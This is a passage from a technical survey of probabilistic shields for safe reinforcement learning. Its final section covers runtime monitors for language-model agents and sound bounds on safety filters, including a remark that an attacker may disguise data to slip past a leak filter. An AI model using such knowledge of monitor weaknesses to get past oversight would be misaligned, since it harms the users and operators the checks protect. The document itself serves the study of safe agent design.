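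One remedy is to ignore the agent's history and decide whether to permit a choice from the current state alone. This memoryless shield needs less data, and Heck and colleagues build it with the same safety test. For the random power manager with a limit of 0.2, it permitted every choice, compared with 84.1% for the offline shield. But it treats an agent that has already taken a risk the same as one that hasn't. In the three-state example with a limit of 0.2, it can therefore permit a particular risky action in the first state or the second, but not both. For the greedy agent in the corridor with a limit of 0.1, it permitted no more than the classical shield.

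The share of permitted choices is also only a rough measure of what an agent loses, because a shield can permit nine out of ten choices and still block the one that leads to the goal.

The constructed shields need more computation than a table of risks. The shield solves a small linear program for each proposed distribution to check whether it is a mixture of permitted ones. Such a mixture is safe because it is never riskier than its riskiest part. With the greedy agent and a limit of 0.2, the offline shield processed between 1,600 and 2,300 queries per second, and the online shield between 700 and 1,800. They used between 40 and 432 megabytes of extra memory. In most cases, the offline shield came close to its final permissiveness after 40,000 steps. Long episodes slow the online construction most. On the small delivery task, its speed fell from 2,200 queries per second with ten-step episodes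 to about 300 with 200-step episodes.

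## Shields that keep a running risk budget

A shield can't observe what an agent would have done if a random outcome had been different, but it can make the agent commit beforehand to how much risk it may take after each possible outcome. In *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall do this with a risk budget, the probability of a violation still allowed from the present state onward. The agent starts each episode with a budget equal to the risk limit. At every step, it decides how to divide the remaining budget among the states it might reach next.

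### Two conditions on every choice

The method has four steps:

1. For each state s, compute a number β(s) that is at least the minimal risk of s. In hazardous states, β is 1.
2. Add the remaining budget q to the state, so that the agent acts on the pair (s, q). The episode starts at (s₀, ν), where ν is the risk limit.
3. Let the agent choose a distribution x over actions and a budget α(s′) for each possible next state s′.
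4. Permit the choice only if it meets two conditions:

Σₐ x(a) Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) × α(s′) ≤ q

α(s′) ≥ β(s′) for every next state s′

The first condition keeps the expected next budget at or below the current one, and the second keeps every budget at or above the bound. The environment then produces a next state s′, and the agent continues from (s′, α(s′)).

On the ice grid, the robot starts with a budget equal to the risk limit, 0.05. It needs a budget of at least 0.1 on the ice and none on the dry cells. If it goes east with probability x and north otherwise, its expected next budget is at least 0.1x. That can't exceed the current budget of 0.05, so x can be at most 0.5. A robot that reaches the ice with a budget of 0.1 may go on to the goal, because that move has a one-in-ten chance of ending in the pit, which requires a budget of 1. A robot that went north has a budget of 0 and has to take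 the detour. With x = 0.5, the robot has the same odds of taking each route as the coin-tossing robot in the previous section, which earned 6.5 points.

The shield would also let the robot assign the ice a risk budget of 1, step onto it only 5% of the time, and then jump into the pit. Only the reward discourages the robot from using its budget so poorly.

The budget also keeps risk within the limit in the example with two optional risks of 0.1 followed by an unavoidable one. With a limit of 0.2, the optimistic shield let an agent take the first risk half the time and the second one always, for a total risk of 0.2305. Under the budget shield, taking the first risk half the time uses 0.05 of the budget. The agent reaches the second state with probability 0.95, so its budget there is at most 0.15/0.95, or about 0.158. Taking the second risk with probability y makes the risk from that point 0.1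 + 0.09y, so y can be at most about 0.64. At that maximum, the total risk is exactly 0.2.

### Why the risk stays within the limit

Every policy the shield permits has a risk of at most ν. This safety theorem follows from the two conditions by induction on the number of steps.

With no steps left, the probability of a violation is 1 in a hazardous state and 0 elsewhere. This is at most the budget, because the second condition requires a hazardous state to have a budget of 1. Now suppose that, for every state and budget, the probability of a violation within n steps is at most the budget. From a safe state with budget q, the probability of a violation within n + 1 steps is the average of the n-step probabilities from the possible next states. By assumption, this is at most the average of the next budgets, which the first condition keeps at or below q. The bound therefore holds for any number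 of steps, and so for an episode of unlimited length. Since the budget starts at ν, the probability of a violation during the episode is at most ν.

This argument does not depend on the agent's objective or what it has learned, so the limit applies from the first training episode. The original theorem covers policies that depend only on the current state and budget. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues extended it in 2026 to policies that depend on the whole history. This matters for training because a learning algorithm may update the agent during an episode.

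The proof needs the agent to have a permitted choice at every step, and for this β must pass a test of its own. In each safe state s, at least one action a must satisfy

Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) × β(s′) ≤ β(s).

An agent with a budget of at least β(s) can then always take that action and give each next state a budget of β(s′). A β that passes this test is called inductive.

If the risk limit is zero and β is exact, the method reduces to the shield from the deletion algorithm. The expected next budget is then zero, so every state the agent might reach must have a budget of zero, and only states with a minimal risk of zero can have that budget.

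*Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* states that training incurs no "constraint violations" once β is known. A violation here is a policy whose risk exceeds the limit, not an accident.

### Computing the bound from above

Value iteration is the usual way to calculate minimal risk. It starts by assigning 1 to hazardous states and 0 to all others. In each round, it replaces the value of every safe state with the lowest expected next-state value that any action achieves. After n rounds, the values are the minimal risks over n steps. They rise towards the true minimal risk, and the program usually stops when a round changes them by less than a small threshold.

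Value iteration can stop far too early if it is set to stop once the estimated risk changes by less than a threshold. Suppose a drone is stuck in a narrow shaft. Whatever it does, each second it hits the wall with probability 0.0005, escapes with probability 0.0005, and otherwise stays where it is. Its true risk of hitting the wall is 0.5. The first round of value iteration raises the estimate from 0 to 0.0005. If the threshold is 0.001, the program stops and returns this estimate, which is a thousandth of the true risk.

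A shield built on this number would let the drone enter the shaft with a budget of 0.01. Each second, the first condition requires the budget to fall by about 0.0005 to account for the chance of a crash. After 19 seconds without a crash or an escape, no choice meets both conditions. The shield then has no safe action to offer, and the drone is still in a place where half of all visits end in a crash.

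The same error occurs in established software. In *Sound Value Iteration*, Quatmann and Katoen (2018) used the model checkers PRISM and Storm to compute a probability whose true value is 0.75. With a threshold of one in a million, both returned 0.7248. *Interval Iteration for Markov Decision Processes* reports a worse case with only 41 states. The correct answer was 0.5, but PRISM returned about 0.1943 and another program, MRMC, returned 0.

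Tightening the threshold usually helps, but it doesn't show how large the remaining error is. A shield needs an upper bound on the minimal risk, and even a very accurate estimate from below can be lower than that risk.

Haddad and Monmege's *Interval Iteration Algorithm for MDPs and IMDPs* adds a second sequence of values that starts at 1 and falls. The true value always lies between the two sequences, so the gap between them bounds the error. For the drone, the upper value after n rounds is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.999ⁿ and the gap is 0.999ⁿ, which falls below 0.001 after about 6,900 rounds. In Quatmann and Katoen's example, interval iteration gave a correct answer but needed roughly 300,000 rounds.

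The upper sequence suits a shield well because it is inductive at every stage. Each round lowers the values or leaves them unchanged, as the test for β requires. Engineers can therefore stop after any round and still have a safe shield. Stopping early only makes β larger and the shield stricter.

The upper values need preparation to reach the right answer. On the ice grid, nothing more happens after the robot reaches the goal, so the goal's value depends only on itself and would stay at its starting value of 1. When computing minimal risk, the remedy is to run the deletion algorithm first and fix the value at 0 in every state where the agent can avoid hazards forever. In the remaining safe states, the agent can't cycle forever without risk, because the states on a risk-free cycle would already have been fixed at 0.

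Rounding errors can also invalidate a bound. In *A Formally Verified IEEE 754 Floating-Point Implementation of Interval Iteration for MDPs*, Kohlen, Schäffeler and colleagues (2025) used a proof assistant to verify interval iteration from its mathematics down to low-level code, including the direction in which the computer rounds each number. Their implementation ran about as fast as existing tools.

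Engineers can check β without trusting the program that produced it. *Fixed Point Certificates for Reachability and Expected Rewards in MDPs* (2025) proves that any set of probabilities that assigns 1 to the hazardous states and passes the inductive test is a valid upper bound on minimal risk. The check takes one round of calculation. Adding a safety margin to an estimate from below does not guarantee that it will pass. If the engineers raise the drone's value from 0.0005 to 0.0105, the next round gives 0.999 × 0.0105 + 0.0005, or about 0.0110. This is higher than 0.0105, so the raised value fails.

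### How much reward the shield costs

Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall prove that if β equals the minimal risk exactly, the best policy under the shield earns as much reward as the best of all policies within the risk limit. The proof takes any policy within the limit and gives each next state a budget equal to the policy's risk from that state. These budgets meet the first condition because a policy's current risk is the average of its risks one step later. They meet the second because no policy's risk is below the minimal risk.

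The comparison includes policies that use their memory of the episode, which can be better than policies that don't. Rewards are discounted but a violation counts equally whenever it happens, so the best safe policy may have to act differently in the same state depending on what came before. Under the shield, the agent needs no memory beyond the budget. Some optimal policy picks one action distribution and one set of budgets for each pair (s, q), although it may still draw its action at random from that distribution.

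As β approaches the minimal risk from above, the best return under the shield approaches the true optimum. This part of the theorem assumes that some policy has a risk strictly below the limit (Slater's condition).

The ice grid shows what can go wrong without it. Suppose the risk limit is zero, the lowest possible, and β is exact except for an error of one in a million in the three cells of the north row. This β is inductive. But a robot at the start has a budget of 0, which is less than the 0.000001 that the north-west corner now requires, so it can only bump into the wall forever. The same happens with any nonzero error, however small. With a limit of 0.001, the budget would cover the error and the robot could take the detour.

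Hamel-De le Court and colleagues bound the reward lost by using the shield. Let d be the largest error in β, and let ε = d / (d + ν − β(s₀)). If an episode's total reward always lies between −B and B, the loss is at most 2Bε. For example, if B = 1, d is one in a million and the gap ν − β(s₀) is 0.01, the loss is at most 0.0002. If the gap is also one in a million, the bound rises to 1, which is half the range of possible rewards.

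### The two branches again

In the two-branch example, the risk limit is 0.5. Before the coin toss, the agent assigns budgets l and r to the left and right branches, and the first condition becomes 0.5l + 0.5r ≤ 0.5, or l + r ≤ 1. In each branch, the agent may take the fatal action with a probability up to that branch's budget.

| Budget on the left | Budget on the right | What the agent may do | Highest risk |
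|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | anything on the left, only the harmless action on the right | 0.5 |
| 0 | 1 | only the harmless action on the left, anything on the right | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | the fatal action up to half the time in either branch | 0.5 |

The agent can also choose any division in between, such as 0.3 and 0.7, but it can't give both branches a budget of 1.

Each division that uses the whole budget corresponds to one of the saturated shields in the previous section, with l in place of p. Here the agent chooses l, and it can learn from the reward which branch makes better use of the budget.

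The budget shield keeps every agent within the limit, and every safe policy can run under it unchanged. This does not contradict the impossibility theorem, which covers shields whose only inputs are the history and the proposed distribution over actions. The budget shield also takes as input the division the agent declared before the toss. An agent that declares 1 for the left and 0 for the right can take the fatal action on the left because it has already given up that option on the right. If it proposes the fatal action on the right anyway, the shield blocks it.

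The shield leaves a safe policy unchanged only if the agent declares suitable risk values. Suppose an agent's policy is to take the fatal action only on the left, and this policy is safe overall. If the agent declares a risk of 0.5 for each side, the shield reduces the probability of the fatal action on the left to 0.5. If an agent doesn't declare risks, someone must work them out from its whole policy before the method can be used.

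A fixed rule for dividing the budget doesn't avoid the problem either. If the shield always split the budget equally, its decisions would again depend only on the history and the proposed actions, so the theorem would apply. Any such rule keeps the agent safe but interferes with some safe policies. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues used a heuristic to choose the budgets in their 2026 experiments. Their safety theorem holds for any budgets that meet the conditions, but the optimality theorem shows only that good budgets exist.

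Heck and colleagues therefore classify the 2025 method as safe learning, describing it as "training policies that account for their own safety budget". Their own shields need no cooperation from the agent.

### Turning budgets into actions

The budget makes the learning problem larger. The budget can be any number between β(s) and 1, so even a grid with 81 cells has infinitely many pairs of state and budget. Besides choosing an action, the agent has to choose a budget for each possible next state.

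A neural network needs a fixed number of outputs, while the set of permitted distributions changes with the state and the budgets. Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall use the fact that any permitted distribution is a mixture of simple distributions over at most two actions. In their implementation, the agent selects a first and a second choice. If the first choice meets the budget condition on its own, the agent takes it. If only the second does, the shield mixes the two and gives the first the highest probability that the budget allows. If neither does, the shield uses a weighted average of the permitted simple distributions.

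A robot at the start of the ice grid with a budget of 0.05 might name east as its first choice and north as its second, with budgets of 0.1 for the ice and 0 for the corner. East alone would need 0.1, which is more than its budget, so the shield picks each action with probability 0.5. The agent doesn't have to learn this probability by trial and error, but it still has to learn which budgets to set.

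Because this translation is fixed before training, the algorithm learns in an ordinary MDP whose states include a budget. MASA's *Probabilistic Shielding*, the documentation for a public version of the software, describes it as an environment wrapper that works with any standard reinforcement learning algorithm.

### Experiments

Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall tested the shield with PPO in six environments, usually with ten training runs each. They calculated β by interval iteration.

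| Environment | States | Risk limit | Steps per episode | Training steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour bomb, first version | 81 | 0.05 | 100 | 25,000 |
| Colour bomb, second version | 900 | 0.05 | 250 | 100,000 |
| Bridge crossing, two versions | 400 each | 0.01 | 600 | 200,000 |
| Media streaming | 462 | 0.001 | 40 | 25,000 |
| Pac-Man | over 100,000 | 0.01 | 1,000 | 500,000 |

In the colour bomb tasks, the agent must reach a coloured zone without stepping on a bomb, and 10% of its moves go in a random wrong direction. In bridge crossing, the agent must get past lava, and 4% of its moves go wrong. The Pac-Man task has one ghost. The state count for that task is for a safety abstraction that leaves out the coins.

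In media streaming, which has no physical hazard, the agent keeps a data buffer from running empty by filling it at a fast or a slow rate, and it may use the fast rate at most 20 times in 40 steps. Until the agent has used up those 20, the minimal risk is zero because it can always choose the slow rate, so any violation comes only from its own choices.

The shielded agent stayed within the risk limit in every environment, during and after training. In the colour bomb and bridge tasks, it also earned at or near the maximum reward of 1. It generally learned slightly more slowly than PPO without a shield. In bridge crossing it was much slower, because the unshielded agent immediately learned to walk straight towards the goal, past the lava, while the shielded one had to find the safer route. It still needed no more than 100,000 steps in any task.

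The other two baselines were PPO-Lagrangian and CPO, which limit expected cost without a shield. Both seemed to learn the safety constraint, but neither achieved a good reward in all the environments. To test whether the strict limits caused this, Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall repeated the tests with a limit of 0.5, three runs per method and settings better suited to long training. CPO then solved the first colour bomb task and media streaming, roughly within the limit but much more slowly than the shielded agent. PPO-Lagrangian solved neither task. In the larger colour bomb task and both bridge tasks, neither method converged within a million steps.

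This comparison favours the shield because it is given the exact probabilities of every transition relevant to safety, while PPO-Lagrangian and CPO have to learn about danger from experience. The results show the value of that knowledge, but not that a shield with a budget makes better use of it than another shield would, because none of the competing methods was a shield. Heck and colleagues also did not include the budget method in their tests a year later.

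At such low limits, the measured safety also adds little to the theorem. Training in media streaming lasts about 625 episodes. An agent with a risk of exactly 0.001 would complete them all without a violation more than half the time, and so would many agents somewhat above the limit. The evidence that the agent met the limit comes from the proof and from the fact that the engineers calculated β using the simulator's actual probabilities.

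Outside a simulator, someone has to supply those probabilities. MASA's software needs a list of the possible next states for each state and their probabilities under each action. A safety abstraction can shorten the list, as in Pac-Man, but the probabilities must still be correct. If the ice is twice as slippery as the model indicates, a robot that uses its whole budget of 0.05 on the crossing has a real risk of 0.1, and the calculation doesn't reveal the error. Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall call it a strong assumption that the probabilities are known, and suggest learning a cautious estimate of the safety dynamics that improves over time. Later work relaxes this assumption. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues divide the budget for the worst case within a set of possible probabilities, and *ProSh* replaces the calculated risks with a trained critic's estimates.

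## Shields built from estimated or simplified models

In June 2026, Hamel-De le Court and colleagues published a version of the budget shield for engineers who have to estimate the transition probabilities. Its model is a robust MDP, in which each transition probability is known only to lie in a given set. The shield permits a choice only if the agent's budget covers it under the worst probabilities in those sets.

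### From samples to worst cases

The construction has five steps:

1. For every state and action, draw N samples of the next state from a simulator and count the outcomes.
2. Turn each count into a Clopper–Pearson interval, which misses the true probability with a chance of at most τ.
3. Add up the chances of error. If the model has ψ transitions, all the intervals are correct at once with probability at least 1 − ψτ. This is the union bound: the chance that at least one of several things goes wrong is at most the sum of their separate chances.
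4. Compute an upper bound β on the minimal risk, as in the previous section, but give each action the worst probabilities its intervals allow.
5. Apply the budget condition with the same worst case, so that the highest possible expected next budget stays within the current one.

Suppose the risk limit on the ice grid is 0.05 and the true slip probability is 0.1, but the engineers saw only 5 slips in 100 crossings. A shield that uses the observed frequency of 0.05 lets the robot cross every time, at twice the permitted risk. The 95% interval for the slip probability runs from 0.016 to 0.113. The robust shield assumes the upper end, 0.113, and therefore lets the robot cross in at most 44% of episodes, for a true risk of 0.044.

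This caution makes the shield stricter than necessary when the data happen to be accurate. With 10 slips in 100 crossings, the upper end of the interval is 0.176, so the robot may cross in only 28% of episodes, while a shield with the exact probability would allow 50%. But a shield built from the observed frequency allows too many crossings whenever the engineers see fewer than 10 slips, which happens about 45% of the time.

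### What the theorems guarantee

The soundness theorem assumes that the safety-relevant part of the model is finite, that β passes the inductive test under the worst probabilities, and that β at the start is no higher than the risk limit. If the true probabilities also lie in the sets, every policy the shield permits has a true risk within the limit, and the agent always has a permitted choice. This guarantee holds with confidence 1 − ψτ. The worst case may differ between steps, so the guarantee also covers a slip probability that drifts during an episode but stays inside its interval.

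The near-optimality theorem bounds the reward lost, compared with the best policy that is safe in the true MDP. It needs some policy whose worst-case risk is below the limit by a margin κ. Rewards must be bounded, and if the shield uses a simplified model, each history in that model must correspond to only one history in the full MDP. For undiscounted rewards, the MDP must be finite and all the probabilities in the sets must agree on which transitions are possible. If the total reward lies between −B and B, the loss is then at most

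2B × [ε + ηH / (κ + ηH)].

Here ε is the loss from an inexact β. The model error η is the largest difference between the probabilities of the same event after one step under the true model and under any model in the sets. H bounds the expected time until an episode reaches either a violation or a region where none can occur. With ε = 0, H = 50 and κ = 0.05, an η of 0.001 gives a bound of B, half the range of possible rewards. Reducing η to 0.0001 lowers the bound to about 0.18B.

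### The experiments

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues compared four budget shields on two variants each of media streaming, the colour bomb grid and Pac-Man. One shield used the exact probabilities, one used point estimates (the observed frequencies), and two were robust. One robust shield used the transition graph, which lists the possible transitions, while the other used only a minimum probability for any possible transition. Each learned model used between 10 and 20,000 samples per state–action pair, and the robust ones had an overall confidence of 95%.

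Both robust shields met the required safety level in every test where they could be built. With too few samples, the intervals in the slippery version of Pac-Man were so wide that no shield could meet the limit. As the number of samples increased, rewards approached those of the shield with exact probabilities. The point-estimate shield often earned high rewards but frequently missed the required safety level at small and moderate sample sizes.

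These tests could detect large failures but not small ones. Each evaluation used 15 episodes for each of three random seeds. Four of the six tasks had a risk limit of 0.5, allowing violations in half of all episodes. The strictest task had a limit of 0.01 and required the agent, after stepping on a bomb, to reach a medic within ten steps and stay there for one more. An agent with a risk of 0.05, five times that limit, would complete 15 episodes without a violation 46% of the time, and all 45 episodes across the three seeds about 10% of the time. Testing alone would require 299 episodes without a violation to show with 95% confidence that the risk is below 0.01.

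The method also depends on a simulator that can start from any state and try any action. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies intervals, the union bound and worst-case analysis to a fixed log of past behaviour. Engineers with only a log can't collect more samples of the actions it rarely records, so the intervals stay widest where the past behaviour was most cautious.

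### Transitions nobody has seen

Suppose an action never led to the pit in N samples. If its true probability of doing so were u, all N samples would miss it with probability (1 − u)ᴺ. The Clopper–Pearson method sets this equal to τ/2, which gives the upper end of the interval:

u = 1 − (τ/2)^(1/N)

For a model with 10,000 transitions and a total error of 0.05, τ is 0.000005. With 20,000 samples, the most that Hamel-De le Court and colleagues used, u is about 0.00065. If every step could carry this unseen risk, the chance of a violation over 1,000 steps could be as high as 0.48. The samples can't rule out a dangerous transition, even if none exists.

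Reducing the 1,000-step figure to 0.01 would take about 1.28 million samples for every state–action pair. The number of transitions matters much less, because it enters only through a logarithm. Even if the whole error of 0.05 were assigned to a single transition, u would still be about 0.00018.

No finite N makes u zero, so a zero-violation guarantee needs outside knowledge such as the transition graph. If the engineers know that a robot on dry ground cannot jump into the pit, they give that transition a probability of exactly zero. The deletion algorithm can then find the zero-violation shield without any samples. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* likewise treats the graph as known and gives each possible transition an interval that excludes zero.

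The alternative is to assume that every possible transition has a probability of at least p_min. If all N samples of an action led to the same cell, the lower end of that cell's interval is (τ/2)^(1/N). Once this exceeds 1 − p_min, any other transition would have a probability below p_min, so the assumption rules it out. With the same τ, this takes about 1,300 samples for a p_min of 0.01 and about 129,000 for a p_min of 0.0001. The conclusion still holds only with the stated confidence, and it depends on p_min being right. If the engineers assume 0.01 but a slip has a probability of 0.001, 1,300 samples contain no slip 27% of the time, and the shield then treats the slip as impossible.

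The confidence level also limits what a small risk limit can mean. Consider a shield that keeps the risk below 0.01 with 95% confidence. Before the engineers draw their samples, the probability that the first episode will end in a violation is at most

0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 0.01 = 0.0595.

The first term, for misleading data sets, accounts for most of the total, so lowering the risk limit further would barely change the total. Raising the confidence to 99.9% reduces it to about 0.011. In the model with 10,000 transitions, the higher confidence requires only about 30% more samples for the same bound on unseen transitions, so there is little reason to combine a strict risk limit with 95% confidence.

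### When the model merges different situations

Confidence intervals account for sampling error, but not for a model that leaves out something important. Suppose the ice has a slip probability of 0.02 in the morning and 0.18 in the afternoon, and the model doesn't include the time of day. Engineers who draw 20,000 samples spread evenly over the day get a 95% interval of roughly 0.096 to 0.104 for the slip probability. With a risk limit of 0.05, the shield then lets the robot cross in 48% of episodes. A robot that works only in the afternoon has a risk of about 0.086, which is above the limit.

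More data would narrow the interval around the wrong number. The engineers could add the time of day to the state, or use an interval that covers both 0.02 and 0.18. The soundness theorem would then apply, since it allows the probability to change within its interval.

A finite model of a system with continuous positions and speeds has to merge some states by treating a whole region as one state. Suppose a robot moves half a metre east at each step and the model divides the floor into cells one metre wide. A robot in the western half of a cell stays in it, and one in the eastern half leaves. The probability of leaving is therefore 0 or 1 depending on the robot's position within the cell, which the model omits, so the only sound interval runs from 0 to 1. Smaller cells narrow such intervals but increase the number of states.

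In *Learning-Based Shielding for Safe Autonomy under Unknown Dynamics*, Reed and Lahijanian (2024) build intervals that cover error from cell size, system noise and the learned dynamics. They point out that earlier shields estimated from data gave guarantees for the estimated MDP but not necessarily for the real system. Their method predicts each step with a Gaussian process whose inputs first pass through a neural network. They tested it on systems that included a simulated spacecraft with a six-dimensional state.

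Their guarantee requires independent samples, noise with a known bound, and dynamics that meet a formal smoothness condition. Engineers must supply a constant for the error bound that limits how sharply the dynamics can vary. If no sample landed on a narrow icy strip of floor, only this constant prevents the model from treating the strip as dry. It serves the same purpose as p_min in a finite MDP.

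### When the agent can't see its own state

Even with a perfect model, a shield can fail if it is wrong about the agent's current state. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Jansen and colleagues, 2023) presents shields for agents whose sensors don't reveal the exact state. The shield keeps a belief support, which is the set of states the agent could be in given its past actions and observations. After each action, the shield replaces this set with every state the agent could have reached from it, then removes those that don't fit the new observation.

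Suppose the robot's only sensor detects whether the ground is dry, and the robot is either at the start or in the middle of the north row. The shield blocks east because moving east from the start leads onto the ice, although it would be safe from the north row. It also blocks south because moving south from the north row leads onto the ice, although a wall would stop the robot at the start. The shield permits north and west.

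If the robot goes north, it ends up in the north-west corner or the middle of the north row, and moving east is now safe from either cell. After two moves east, it must be in the north-east corner, so it can go south to the goal.

A set of states can be unsafe even if every state in it is safe on its own, because the agent has to choose one action for all of them. The deletion algorithm therefore has to run on sets of states, and a model with n states has up to 2ⁿ − 1 of these.

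As with the deletion algorithm, the engineers don't need to know any probabilities. Carr and colleagues prove that, when the only requirement is to avoid bad states, a shield computed on a partial model is valid as long as the model includes every transition that can really happen. (The paper's sentence introducing this theorem states the condition backwards.) Some of their shields also keep the agent out of dead ends from which it can't reach its goal. These shields need the exact list of transitions, because an extra one could make a dead end look as if it had an exit.

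The experiments covered six grid tasks with 5,000 training episodes each. On average, the unshielded agent violated the requirement in 3,153 of these episodes and the shielded agent in none. An agent that received the belief support as an extra input but had no shield still made unsafe choices. The belief support describes where the agent may be now, but not which actions will lead to a violation later.

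The shield's guarantee depends on the list of possible sensor readings as much as on the list of transitions. If any reading can occur in any state, however rarely, an observation never removes a state from the belief support, so the robot's readings are of no use to this shield. Engineers who ignore the rare readings lose the zero-violation guarantee.

### Shields that learn their own model

When inputs are complex, such as camera images, engineers often can't list all the states. *Do Androids Dream of Electric Fences?* (He, León and Belardinelli, 2021) introduced latent shielding, an early attempt to build a shield without such a list. A neural network learns to compress observations into a short internal description, predict how that description changes, and label predicted states as safe or unsafe. For each proposed action, the shield uses this network to simulate several futures and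 overrides the action if too many contain a safety violation.

The test is coarse even if the network is perfect. With 20 simulated futures and a threshold of 15%, the shield allows up to three violations, so it accepts an action with a 10% risk about 87% of the time. The simulations also cover only two steps in the grid tasks and six in a driving task.

He et al. state that the method gives up formal guarantees and the agent has to visit unsafe states in training to learn to recognize them. They also leave the shield off at first, because an untrained network might label every state unsafe and prevent the exploration that would correct it. On a fixed grid, agents with the shield averaged 1,262 training violations, compared with 2,306 without it. Agents whose shield had direct access to the simulator had none. When the grid changed from episode to episode, the learned shield reduced training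 violations by only 8%.

Anderson, Chaudhuri and Dillig (2022), in *Guiding Safe Exploration with Weakest Preconditions*, also learn a model, but add an explicit error bound and calculate backwards from the safety requirement. In their example, a car drives at 0.9 with a speed limit of 1. An acceleration of a changes its speed by 0.1a, with an error of at most 0.01 per step. To keep within the limit for two steps, the accelerations a₀ and a₁ must satisfy

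0.9 + 0.1a₀ + 0.01 ≤ 1 and 0.9 + 0.1a₀ + 0.1a₁ + 0.02 ≤ 1.

If the agent proposes a₀ = 1, the shield reduces it to 0.9, and the car then has to brake slightly. This calculation is exact for the assumed error, but the error bound comes from the learned model. Their definition of safe exploration exempts the first policy from the safety requirement, since nothing is known about the environment before that policy runs.

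Goodall and Belardinelli's *RECREG*, from October 2026, has stronger theory. Its step limits, described earlier, apply to the risk if a backup policy takes over after the proposed action, whereas latent shielding simulates the agent continuing with its own policy. It trains the backup policy alongside the agent's own and has three modes. The first uses exact transition probabilities, the second estimates them from observed transitions, and the third learns the risk directly without a model.

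The second mode requires a finite lookahead of H steps and an estimated next-state distribution within ε′/H of the true one for every state and action, measured in the same way as η above. The errors over H steps then add up to at most ε′, so the shield can allow for them by requiring the estimated risk to be at least ε′ below the limit.

To reach this accuracy, the agent needs on the order of (H/ε′)² × |S| × log(|A||S|/δ) visits to each state–action pair, where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions and δ is the allowed chance of error. For a model with 100 states, a lookahead of 10 steps and a total risk limit of 0.05 spread over 100 steps, the limit per step is 0.0005, and ε′ has to be smaller still. The formula gives over 40 billion visits per pair, before multiplying by the logarithm and an unstated constant. These visits must include the dangerous actions the shield is meant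 to block. If the agent collects the data itself, the guarantee doesn't cover it during that time.

The third mode's guarantee holds only in the limit of unlimited learning. Both learned modes reached the required safety level in almost all of the experimental tasks, which were small grid and control tasks run with ten random seeds each. These results cover only the last 100 training episodes, so they exclude violations from early in training.

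Goodall and Belardinelli also compared the exact mode with the risk-budget shield from the previous section. Both had the true transition probabilities.

| Task | Required safety | *RECREG*: return; safety | Budget shield: return; safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Media streaming | 0.96 | −21.4; 0.951 | −26.0; 0.990 |
| Bridge crossing | 0.95 | 1.000; 1.000 | 0.933; 0.978 |
| Colour bomb | 0.99 | 26.3; 0.997 | 19.0; 0.985 |
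| Small Pac-Man | 0.99 | 0.995; 0.997 | 0.966; 0.993 |

*RECREG* received more reward than the budget shield in every task. Goodall and Belardinelli attribute this to the budget shield's larger action space, which makes learning harder. The best policy under an exact budget shield is as good as any safe policy, so the table measures how well the agents learned, not how much reward the shields allow. Each method fell slightly short of the required safety once, by no more than the reported margin of error.

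Goodall and Belardinelli describe a looser alternative to dividing the risk limit evenly over the steps. After each step, the shield subtracts only the immediate risk of a violation from the budget and adjusts the rest to account for the agent having survived. Under this rule, the total risk can exceed the limit.

Suppose the budget is 0.1 and an action leads with equal probability to a safe state or to one with an unavoidable risk of 0.18. The risk after the action is 0.09 and there is no immediate violation, so the shield accepts the action and leaves the budget at 0.1. In the safe state, it can then accept another action with a risk of 0.09. The total risk is 0.5 × 0.18 + 0.5 × 0.09 = 0.135, which exceeds the budget. The budget shield avoids this error because it makes the agent divide the budget between the two states beforehand.

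Another version of *RECREG* uses DreamerV3, an algorithm that learns a neural model of its environment, and checks actions by simulating them in that model. In the Atari game Seaquest, it earned more reward than the methods it was compared with and had a low violation rate. Its guarantees carry over from the small tasks only if the neural model is accurate enough, which the experiments don't establish.

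### Model checking for language-model agents

In a language-model agent, a large language model chooses the actions, such as commands to software tools or to a household robot. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) observes that a shield needs a model of the environment and a specification to check against that model, and that such agents typically have neither. Shields are still suitable for dangers that engineers can specify in advance, such as irreversible tool calls and breaches of permissions.

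When an MDP of the task exists, engineers can analyse the language model as a policy. *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* (2025) does this with the model checker Storm. The result depends on the MDP being correct and on the language model always giving the same action in the same state. An agent that samples its answers or reacts to its conversation history doesn't meet the second condition.

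*ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025), originally called Pro2Guard, uses recorded runs to estimate a Markov chain, a model with transition probabilities but no actions to choose. Each state in the chain is a combination of a few true-or-false facts, such as whether the stove is on and whether the agent is in the kitchen. During a task, the monitor looks up the probability that the agent will stay safe and intervenes if that probability falls below a threshold.

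The accompanying theorem guarantees with 95% confidence that the estimated probability is within 0.1 of the true one. For household tasks, it requires between 530 and about 100,000 recorded runs, depending on the task, but Wang and colleagues used 30. The theorem also assumes that the chosen facts capture everything about the past that affects the future. Since the chain describes how one agent behaved in the recorded runs, it can be wrong for a different language model or a new kind of instruction, whereas the guarantees for the shields in earlier sections hold for any agent.

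In household tasks with GPT-4o-mini, the agent behaved unsafely in 40.6% of runs without the monitor. Adding a warning to the agent's prompt, which the agent could ignore, reduced this to 14.1%, while task completion fell from 59.4% to 47.7%. Stopping the agent instead reduced unsafe runs to 2.6% and completion to 10.4%. In a separate test on a self-driving system that doesn't use a language model, the earliest warning came 38.66 seconds before a collision, but at the threshold that produced this warning, the monitor also raised an alarm in every safe run.

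Rules for software agents often rely on detectors that can fail, such as a filter for personal data. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues, 2026) calculates an upper bound on the probability that the agent breaks a rule, without assuming that the detectors fail independently. Two filters that each miss a leak with probability 0.01 will both miss it with probability 0.0001 if their failures are independent, but with probability 0.01 if they always fail together. A sound bound has to use the larger figure. The bound still depends on each filter's miss probability of 0.01, which an attacker may be able to raise by disguising the data.

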